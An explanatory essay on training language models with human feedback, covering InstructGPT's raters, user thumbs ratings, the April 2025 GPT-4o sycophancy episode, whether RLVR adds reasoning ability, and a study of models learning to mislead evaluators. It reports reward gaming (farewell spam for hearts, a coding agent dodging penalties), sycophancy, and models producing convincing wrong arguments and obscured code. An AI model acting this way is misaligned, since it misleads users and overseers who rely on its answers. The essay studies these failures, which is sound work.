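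The contractors for OpenAI's InstructGPT had to work out what each user wanted and judge whether an answer was helpful, truthful and harmless. These aims can conflict, for instance when a user asks for something harmful. In the training data, the contractors put helpfulness first, because teaching the model to refuse would have involved design decisions that the researchers left for later. In the final evaluation, they instead prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness, the aims the researchers really cared about.

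Putting helpfulness first seems unlikely to protect privacy. Besides ranking the answers, the contractors gave each one a mark for quality and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it invented facts, contained violence or gave harmful advice. None of the questions was about personal information, and OpenAI had already filtered such information out of the training requests. A contractor could still have marked down an answer that revealed somebody's address, perhaps as inappropriate for a customer assistant, but little in the process prompted them to do so.

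Instructions can also have unintended effects. The researchers had told the contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and they suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model wrote that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved.

### How often did the raters agree?

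When two contractors judged the same pair of answers, they agreed 73 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they had chosen at random. OpenAI hired a second group from the same firms without the screening test, and its members agreed with one another 77 per cent of the time.

In the phone-number example, 82 per cent of raters preferred a refusal to a disclosure. Two raters picked at random would agree about that pair with probability 0.82² + 0.18², or 70 per cent, which is close to the average agreement rate in InstructGPT's data. That average probably combines pairs on which nearly everyone agreed with pairs that divided people evenly. OpenAI could not easily tell which were which, because most comparisons were each judged by a single contractor to save money.

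The researchers also tested whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of particular contractors. They split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and used them to predict the choices of the fifth. The predictions were right 69.6 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for contractors whose choices were in the training data. A reward model could predict a new contractor's choice almost as well as another contractor could. This is good evidence that the contractors shared a standard, though they all came from the same small workforce and followed the same instructions.

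Ouyang and colleagues specify whose standard the ratings reflected. The contractors applied the researchers' instructions to requests that OpenAI's customers had chosen to send. For much of the project, those customers came from a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI's own employees. The contractors had to guess what the customers wanted and could not see where an answer would be used.

### What the ratings changed

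The contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. RLHF on the largest model took less than 2 per cent of the computing that OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3, so it improved answers for these customers with far less computing than building a bigger model would have taken.

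GPT-3 could gain some of that advantage without any training. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text to put before each request to GPT-3 that would make it behave like an assistant. With the best text they found, GPT-3 lost 71 per cent of the comparisons instead of 85 per cent.

InstructGPT also invented information less often. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text supplied, it did so in 21 per cent of its answers, against 41 per cent for GPT-3. But a model that raters prefer is not necessarily more truthful. The smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, although raters preferred its answers to those of a GPT-3 model a hundred times larger.

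The results on toxic language suggest that InstructGPT had mainly learned to do what users asked. When the prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent less toxic text than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced more of it than GPT-3.

The choice of tasks also mattered. The researchers trained two other versions of GPT-3, one on FLAN and one on T0, which are collections of public test tasks with written instructions. Each version was trained on about a million examples. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78 per cent of the time and to the T0 version 79 per cent of the time. The researchers explain that public tests tend to use tasks with short, checkable answers, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18 per cent of what customers asked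 for.

InstructGPT's training lowered scores on some of those public tests: SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension; HellaSwag, which tests the choice of a sensible continuation; and translation from French to English. The researchers call such losses an "alignment tax". The drop in DROP scores is relevant to reasoning because the test's questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic with facts from a passage.

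Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning reduced the decline in InstructGPT's benchmark scores. The model then did better than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still worse on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Increasing the KL penalty worked less well, because it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP. A model can thus become much more pleasant to use while getting worse at a task that nobody was rating.

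### Experts, rubrics and AI raters

InstructGPT's contractors generally skipped requests that needed expertise they did not have. That was tolerable for short stories, but it is a serious gap for a developer who wants better answers about medicine or advanced mathematics. One solution is to hire specialists. Another is to have a model do most of the grading against experts' answers or rubrics (lists of criteria that a good answer should meet), as in the training of Nemotron 3.5 Super. Once someone has used their judgement to write a rubric, a model can apply it to any number of answers.

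Han and colleagues write that Meta's helpfulness and safety reward models learned from "expert annotators", by which they mean people trained to follow written guidelines. InstructGPT's contractors would also count as experts under that definition.

Developers have also begun to write down the behaviour they want and generate training data from that document. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) report in *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, that post-training now often includes such data but that human feedback is still central. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its rewards take into account whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for its models) and whether users like it. The effect of a human rating therefore depends on how much weight the developer gives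 it relative to the other rewards.

AI raters are cheap, but they can also be inconsistent. Sharma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to judge whether answers encouraged users to hand over their decisions. It sometimes judged two answers with the same advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". A policy trained on those judgments could learn to add the phrase without changing the advice.

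### Thumbs compared with paid comparisons

Developers get thumbs-up ratings from users for free, and the user usually knows what the request was for, which a contractor has to guess. A user who has just run a piece of code also knows whether it worked.

Few users rate the output they receive. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers who used the company's internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6 per cent. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) tested a public website that uses AI to review research papers, and counted 690 votes on 27,587 comments, or 2.5 per cent. At Meta, about one answer in a thousand received a heart, so the 100,000 hearts in Han and colleagues' training set correspond to roughly 100 million answers. Only a company with a very large product can collect ratings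 on that scale.

The people who give ratings and the conversations they rate aren't typical either. Hearts were concentrated in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them when saying goodbye. Sharma and colleagues point out that as models make fewer basic mistakes, people have less reason to complain, so emotional conversations may make up a growing share of the rated ones even if users behave as before.

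It is often unclear what a click means. Users of the paper-reviewing site could also mark a comment as resolved, and they did this for 24 per cent of the comments they liked and 41 per cent of those they disliked. The researchers suspect that some people used the button to dismiss comments they disagreed with, rather than to show that they had acted on them. A thumbs-up is also ambiguous, because an answer may contain a sound explanation, an invented reference and a kind remark, and the rating does not show which of these the user liked. In the Claude data that Sharma and colleagues analysed, a single rating covered the whole conversation.

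Comparisons avoid part of this problem because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. Both answers respond to the same request at the same point in a conversation, so if a user's good mood or an enjoyable topic raises both scores equally, the effect cancels out. A single rating has no second answer to subtract, so the reward model may credit the answer with an effect of the situation.

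In Meta's data, for example, messages containing the word "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, presumably because people like to say thank you when they leave a pleasant conversation. The classifier gave farewells high scores, and the policy learned to produce them. In the version that gave hearts the most weight, the share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.7 to 2.8 per cent, and that version sometimes said goodbye at every turn to users who had typed gibberish. A rater comparing a farewell with a useful reply in the middle of a conversation would be unlikely to choose the farewell.

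Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on single ratings instead of comparisons. They took Anthropic's public data on helpfulness, which consists of comparisons, kept one answer from each pair and labelled it good or bad according to whether it had won. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3 per cent less accurate at predicting comparisons than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. A reward model can therefore learn from single ratings, but every label in this experiment still came from someone who had seen two answers and picked one. The experiment did not test the harder problem that real users choose when to rate and have their own reasons for doing so.

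Paid raters also have an advantage in protecting privacy, because a developer can instruct them to reject answers that expose a third person's private information. Users who click a thumbs button get no instructions.

### Training on real users' reactions

Han and colleagues' live test is unusually informative because only the weight on hearts differed between the three versions of the chatbot. Each version answered at least a million prompts. Hearts rose by 9.7 per cent with a weight of 0.1 and by 28 per cent with a weight of 0.3. Even after the larger rise, hearts were still rare, having gone from about 100 per 100,000 answers to 128. The average score from the helpfulness reward model fell from 1.53 to 1.46 at the lower weight and to 1.28 at the higher one. The rate of unsafe answers on a set of hostile prompts rose from 11.4 per cent to just under 13 per cent at both weights.

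Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The tone became more cheerful, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the classifier's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts. But it was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so the researchers considered it useful mainly for tone and style. Hearts may still partly reflect satisfaction. New users who gave hearts to a larger share of answers on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in the second week, though enthusiastic people might do both anyway.

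Other researchers look for feedback in what users type next. In a reply such as "that fixed it" or "you forgot the second column", the user judges the previous answer and may also explain what was wrong. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the mood of each follow-up message and found a positive or negative signal in about 8 per cent of turns, more than 13 times the share with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The model's labels matched those of human readers in 75 per cent of a sample. Negative messages were about seven times as common as positive ones. The researchers suggest this is because people must often complain to get a better answer, but seldom need to praise a good one. On the paper-reviewing site, by contrast, likes outnumbered dislikes by 407 to 283, so developers might get quite different impressions of a product from button ratings and from follow-up messages.

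*WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on this kind of evidence, using WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to OpenAI's models. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82 per cent contained no explicit feedback and 17 per cent were negative. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) use the same collection to rewrite poor answers according to the user's complaint, and to train a reward model that takes account of each user's earlier conversations. Both methods improved instruction-following and personalisation over strong baselines. The second requires a long-term profile of the user, which is itself a store of personal information. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) aims to learn directly from conversations, without ratings or any other outside judgement.

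Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, give reasons for caution. They used KTO, the method for single ratings, to train two 7-billion-parameter models on answers that users had praised or criticised in two sets of conversations. Vicuna, which had already been trained as an assistant, stayed close to its original score of 6.09 out of 10 on a short set of questions. On a harder set, its score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with one source of conversations and to 24.3 with the other. Mistral, which started much lower, improved on the short set with both sources but gained substantially on the harder set with only one.

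Training on new answers from a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, usually helped far more. On the harder questions, it helped slightly more when the researchers chose conversations at random than when they chose ones containing complaints. Inaccurate labels may be part of the problem. When GPT-4o-mini searched whole conversations for feedback, it found only 36 per cent of the cases that human readers had marked, and 39 per cent of the cases it flagged were not feedback. The results therefore apply less to carefully collected ratings than to feedback that a model has to find.

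Liu and colleagues also read some of the praise and found that users tended to praise a model for complying with a request that it should have refused. In one of the two collections, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get round the model's safeguards, and users gave the praise to encourage it to carry out harmful tasks. *WildReward* reports that users also complain about correct refusals. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3 per cent of answers and were about as common among criticised answers as among praised ones. But a refusal may be right when a user asks for someone's private details, so a bias that is barely visible in the whole collection could still matter a good deal for those requests.

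Coding tools can learn from users' actions instead of their opinions. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its autocompletion model on which suggestions programmers accept, and the model handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a similar process for the company's coding agent, which writes and edits whole pieces of a program, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. They turn users' responses into rewards, update the agent, test it and release a new version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the agent's edits were 2.3 per cent more likely to remain in the code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1 per cent.

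Whether users keep or delete code is probably a better sign of its quality than a heart reaction, but how this feedback is collected still matters. Cursor at first discarded examples in which its agent issued an invalid command. Because these failures never received a negative reward, the agent began to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting those examples as failures. The reward was also partly based on edits, so the agent could avoid penalties by asking questions instead of writing risky code, and the team had to change the reward again.

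A user also cannot mark down a mistake they have not noticed. Sharma and colleagues searched more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude, from late 2024 to late 2025, for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for instance by confirming a theory of persecution or scripting every message in a romance. These conversations received thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was well below average when users had sent a message Claude had written and then regretted it, but above average when users had come to believe something false. Most of the users with false beliefs expressed no regret.

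The researchers then tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 artificial prompts designed to invite this behaviour, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers neither increased the behaviour nor reduced it by much. The reward model did not reliably discourage the behaviour, but it did better than one would expect from the raw thumbs ratings.

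### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-known case of thumbs data going wrong, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what pleased them rather than what was accurate or warranted. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers had studied sycophancy before, but this failure occurred in a product that 500 million people used each week.

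The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, changes to ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to sycophancy when combined with the others. The company believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

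Adding a new reward can weaken the effect of an existing one, even if the existing one is unchanged. Suppose that a candid answer and a flattering answer start out equally likely, and that the primary reward scores the candid one 1 point higher. Under the formula for the best policy with β = 0.5, the model gives the candid answer 88 per cent of the time. Now add a thumbs reward that scores the flattering answer 1 point higher, and give it half the weight of the primary reward. The candid answer's lead shrinks to 0.5 points, and its share falls to 73 per cent. If the thumbs reward instead has one and a half times the primary reward's weight, the share is 27 per cent. OpenAI's account gives no weights, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism and do not show how much of the real change came from the thumbs reward.

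OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which test a model on fixed sets of questions before release, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone and style. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. The release tests did not include an evaluation for it. Despite the testers' concerns, OpenAI released the model because the users in the trial had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

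The A/B test was a weak check for this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, but the update had added thumbs ratings to the training reward. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up should earn more of them whether its answers have become better or only more flattering. The testers were applying a different standard, so their doubts deserved more weight than their small number suggested.

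By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night, to reduce the harm quickly, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let more people test models before release. In its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI also cited the combination of changes and the weakened primary reward, so it would be wrong to blame the thumbs data alone. OpenAI did not give up the thumbs signal, which it described as often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong.

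Most of the remedies in the second account concerned how OpenAI decides whether to release a model. The company promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability and a poor personality, as reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them exactly and the A/B results looked good. It said it would add evaluations for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before general release. It also promised to announce small updates and describe their known limitations. It had said little about this update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

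## Does RLHF make a model reason better?

The GPT-4o update showed that people can come to prefer a model's answers for reasons that have little to do with how well it reasons. When approval rises on problems that need careful thought, there are three possible explanations. Training may have made the model more reliable at using an ability it already had, so that it now succeeds on the first attempt instead of the tenth. It may have added an ability, so that the model solves problems it previously could not solve in any number of attempts. Or the answers may look better reasoned but be wrong as often as before.

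Ratings alone cannot separate these, so researchers need problems with known answers.

### Early tests at Anthropic and OpenAI

InstructGPT's scores had fallen on several benchmarks, raising the worry that RLHF makes models less capable in general. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this at Anthropic on models of several sizes, up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers asked a model for help with any text-based task and chose the better of two replies at each turn. In other conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. The researchers then averaged each model's accuracy over seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and reading. RLHF lowered this average for the small models. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher after RLHF when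 given only the question, and about the same when the prompt included worked examples.

This looks like an ability drawn out rather than added. Worked examples show a base model what kind of answer the task calls for, and after RLHF the larger models seem to have needed less showing. (The small models may have suffered partly because the feedback came from conversations with the 52-billion-parameter ones.)

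A test on programming gave a similar result. The feedback contained hardly any code, yet RLHF raised the largest model's score on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, whether the model had one attempt at each exercise or a hundred. But the gain was modest, and the model without RLHF scored slightly higher than the RLHF model when the researchers put a couple of code examples before each exercise. When they put faulty code there instead, RLHF did not improve the model's score.

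The finished assistant could also reason very badly. It answered yes when asked whether five is greater than seven. When a researcher objected that seven is five plus two, it discussed relative magnitudes and ended by calling five the smaller number.

A year later OpenAI gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice questions from 28 exams and parts of exams, once before RLHF and once after. The average score was 73.7 per cent before and 74.0 per cent after. Scores rose on 13 of the exams and fell on 15. Chemistry rose from 58.3 to 71.7 per cent, while microeconomics fell from 90.0 to 76.7. Most of this variation is probably noise, since the microeconomics test had only 30 questions and the drop amounts to four of them.

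To help the base model in this comparison, each prompt included worked examples with explanations, and the model wrote its own explanation before choosing a multiple-choice answer. The exams are therefore a good test of whether RLHF added ability, but they reveal little about how the two models would handle an ordinary request. OpenAI left out the written questions because the RLHF model's skill at following instructions would probably have given it an advantage.

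GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, improved a great deal after RLHF. The base model had scored only slightly better than the older GPT-3.5. However, OpenAI did not check whether the feedback data contained any of the test questions. Post-training also made the model's probabilities less accurate. Before it, when GPT-4 gave a set of answers a probability of 80 per cent, about 80 per cent of them were right. Afterwards, the probabilities matched the share of correct answers much less closely, which made them less useful to developers for deciding which answers to trust.

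### Why an overall judgement is a weak signal

Suppose a model writes a ten-step solution with a sign error in step seven. If a rater notices the error and prefers a different solution, training lowers the probability of all ten steps, including the six correct ones before the error. If the rater misses the error, they may prefer this solution, and training then makes the error more likely. A comparison gives at most one bit of information about a solution of any length, and the reliability of that bit depends on how well the rater checks the solution.

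The formula for the best policy shows roughly how much the raters' checking matters. Suppose a model gives a sound solution half the time and a fluent but mistaken one the other half. If 60 per cent of raters prefer the sound solution, the reward model learns a gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β at 0.5, training raises the model's share of sound solutions from 50 to 69 per cent. If the raters are slightly less careful and 60 per cent prefer the mistaken solution because its error is subtle, the share falls to 31 per cent. The model then gets worse at the task, even though raters like its answers more.

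When Bai and colleagues asked the model for the etymology of "gaol", its answer was plausible but slightly wrong, and most readers would have needed a reference book to find the errors. They warned that raters do not properly penalise errors this subtle, and that developers should perhaps not rely on human feedback where human judgement is not the best source of information.

One remedy is to have people rate each step of a solution. In the ten-step example, the penalty would then fall on step seven, and the six steps before it would earn credit. This takes far more labour, and the raters must be able to follow the argument.

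In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. On grade-school problems, both produced similar numbers of wrong answers, but feedback on final answers alone left more solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. Among solutions with a correct answer, the share with a reasoning error fell from 14.0 per cent, the best previous result, to 3.4 per cent when the researchers used feedback on steps or reward models that imitated it.

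The difference between feedback on steps and feedback on final answers was larger on harder problems. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, published in 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps of solutions to competition mathematics problems. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on whether the final answer was right, then used each to pick the best of 1,860 solutions to every test problem. The model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of the problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for the model trained on final answers and 69.6 per cent for choosing the most common answer. The researchers used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so the figures measure how useful each kind of feedback is for identifying good reasoning.

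### What changed when programs checked the answers

RLVR, in which a program checks the answer, returns to judging only the result. This feedback is less detailed than step ratings, but the program is rarely wrong about the answer, costs almost nothing to run and can run continuously. According to *Reasoning Training & Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, a model may go through the same questions hundreds or thousands of times. Over many rounds, a sound step that appears more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones becomes more probable, even though nobody has marked it as sound. People could not supply nearly enough judgements for this.

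In 2022 and 2023, STaR and similar projects rewarded models for reasoning that led to correct answers, but on a smaller scale or at the expense of other abilities. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models trained this way successfully on a large scale, and Lambert lists 14 notable reports on reasoning models from the first half of 2025. He thinks the method succeeded when it did partly because it needs a capable starting model, and models became good enough only around 2024.

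Models trained with RLVR also write out long reasoning before they answer, often thousands of tokens on a hard problem, and longer reasoning is associated with more correct answers. Early RLHF also made answers longer, but the extra length only slightly increased raters' preference for them.

The gains can be large. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that average single-attempt accuracy across several mathematics benchmarks rose from 54.5 to 65.4 per cent for ProRL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 43.0 to 61.3 per cent for DAPO-32B, which has 32 billion. On a hard puzzle about colouring the points of a network, ProRL's accuracy rose from 12 to 96 per cent.

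Some of the improvement is fragile, however. Tian, Blaschko and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reasoning Abilities Under Non-Ideal Conditions After RL-Fine-Tuning*, trained four models of 7 to 24 billion parameters with GRPO and then added distractions to the test questions. One question about how many beers Tim bought in two shops also mentions, between the purchases, that OpenAI had released ChatGPT and that the weather was hot. Training improved the models' scores on clean questions, but the scores dropped significantly when the questions contained irrelevant sentences or stray symbols, or when the researchers told the models to consider every option in turn before answering. These drops compare the same trained model on clean and altered questions, so they don't show that reinforcement learning made the models easier to distract.

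### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Everyone agrees that RLVR makes a model more likely to solve a problem on one attempt. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets a model solve problems that were out of reach before. To find out, they use a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has a chance $p$ of solving a problem on one attempt, then

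$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Training can raise this figure when the model gets one attempt at each problem and lower it when the model gets many. For example, on a test with two problems, an untrained model might solve problem A on 5 per cent of attempts and problem B on 1 per cent. Training might raise A to 60 per cent but, as a side effect, leave the model unable to solve B.

| | 1 attempt, before | 1 attempt, after | 100 attempts, before | 100 attempts, after |
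|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 5% | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Problem B | 1% | 0% | 63% | 0% |
| Average | 3% | 30% | 81% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), on mathematics, programming and problems with images. They repeatedly found that the trained versions solved more problems with one attempt, but that the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. At 128 attempts, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of one mathematics benchmark than its trained version. During one training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while the share of problems solved in 256 attempts kept falling.

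For two competition problems, the researchers also checked how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found that they were among its most likely solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to produce good reasoning but does not create new kinds of reasoning. Distillation, in which a small model imitates the written reasoning of a stronger one, did allow the small model to solve more problems, however many attempts it was given.

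Wu and colleagues compared the models problem by problem and allowed far more attempts, up to 8,192 on most of the mathematics problems. Out of 3,404 questions, a later version of ProRL solved 48 that its starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. Losses exceeded gains for every model they tested, though both numbers were small for the 14-billion-parameter models. The colouring puzzle is consistent with these results, since the starting model also solved every instance when given 2,048 attempts.

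The losses seem to come from the way RLVR concentrates a model's answers, since other training on the same problems did not cause them. Wu and colleagues trained two versions of one base model, one with SFT and the other with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On a benchmark of science and engineering problems, the DAPO version solved 40.8 per cent with one attempt and the SFT version 36.0. With 256 attempts, the SFT version solved 66.9 per cent, the base model 63.2 and the DAPO version 55.1.

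There are good reasons not to treat these results as a fixed limit. One is that the base model may have reached some correct answers by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition that both teams used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would almost certainly produce the right one within 8,192 attempts. A base model gives more varied answers than a trained one and should therefore be right by luck more often, so its lead on the AIME at 8,192 attempts (28 problems solved against 25) proves little. Luck is unlikely to explain everything, though. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and in five of the six clear cases they found at least one solution with sound reasoning. The same pattern appears in programming, where it is very hard to pass all the tests by accident.

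The starting models also matter. ProRL began from a model that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add. Still, Wu and colleagues found that on three of the puzzle types, including another colouring task, ProRL kept its lead through every increase in the number of attempts. ProRL's developers argue that losses occur mainly in fields where the base model is already well trained, and that long reinforcement learning can add a good deal elsewhere.

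The mathematics also allows new abilities in practice. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the best policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 when β, the weight of the KL penalty, is 0.1. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts would then solve it 96 per cent of the time, and anyone using the model would call that a new ability. Without the KL penalty, there is no such limit on how much the odds can increase.

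Training can reinforce a correct answer only if one appears among the model's samples, and if the model succeeds once in a million attempts, that may never happen. Lambert reports that many developers therefore train only on problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time, and that some save harder problems for later. By then the model may have improved enough on the easier problems to solve the harder ones occasionally. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this kind of curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

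The evidence from 2025 shows what particular training recipes did to fairly small open models. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for longer would eventually overtake its base model, and suggested trying better exploration and tasks with many rounds of interaction. The dispute matters less to users than it may seem, because they usually get one answer per question. A correct solution among a thousand wrong ones is useful only if there is an easy way to recognise it.

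The case for new ability is weaker for RLHF than for RLVR. RLHF's reward predicts human approval, which is less accurate than a program's check, and developers normally keep the KL penalty. When Yue and colleagues added a small KL penalty to RLVR, the model's accuracy on one attempt stayed about the same, but it solved far fewer problems in 128 attempts. The one result here that favours RLHF is Anthropic's 2022 programming test, in which the model still did better after RLHF when it had a hundred attempts at each exercise.

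### Wrong answers that convince people

If raters cannot tell good reasoning from bad, RLHF could teach a model to be persuasive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether this happens in ordinary training, when nobody intends it.

In their reading task, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question and two possible answers, and had to choose one answer and argue for it. The researchers first trained Llama-2-7B to imitate human answers and then trained it further with PPO, using one of two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments on this task, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. For the programming task, they used a 7-billion-parameter coding model and rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem,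 because their human evaluators also tended to check programs with a couple of simple tests. The programming setup is strictly speaking RLVR with a poor checker, since it used no human preference data.

Then 35 freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or students, judged answers to the reading questions. They could see the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students of computer science or electronics judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether the model had produced an answer before or after the training. Each task had 250 questions.

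| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in answers that evaluators approved | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before → after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before → after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the answers were hardly ever more correct than before. In one of the reading experiments, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They still used the full three minutes on the reading questions after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless.

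The evaluators' comments help explain the result. Before training, they could often spot a wrong answer because, for instance, it started by defending one option and finished with the other. After training, the arguments were consistent and cited invented statistics or carefully chosen fragments of the passage. Wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, and often passed every test the evaluators thought of. As a check on their method, Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often.

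Many researchers cited these findings as a natural example of RLHF going wrong. In 2026 Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll disputed that interpretation in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the blog of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They had wanted to build on the experiment and noticed that their copy of the reading model gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98 per cent of its answers.

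This happened because, in the published code, the reward models received the question, the two options and the argument but not the passage, so they could not check whether an argument was true. The policy received only the first few hundred tokens of the passage. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, it judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened ones did not contain enough to answer the question. In those cases the policy could only guess, and the reward model could only favour guesses that sounded good. In the programming task, the code also truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

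They then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, but switched to Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts. They had it reason before answering and gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had slipped from about 52 to about 50. In a further run they kept Llama 3.1 and the reasoning but went back to the missing and shortened passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving both models the full passage.

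The re-examination covers only one of the three experiments, because each run took eight specialised chips about three days, and it had no human evaluators. At 72 per cent accuracy, more than a quarter of the answers are still wrong, and nobody has tested whether people find these wrong answers more convincing than the ones the model gave before training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll still think that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this problem has already appeared in products that trained on users' reactions.

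The original researchers stand by their claim. They replied that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate a person who has no time to check a long text, and that studies of AI debate had done something similar. They said that shortened inputs are common in popular training software and that many companies can't avoid them, though the largest laboratories may be able to. They described intention as a matter of degree and said it was worth knowing how such details of training affect deception.

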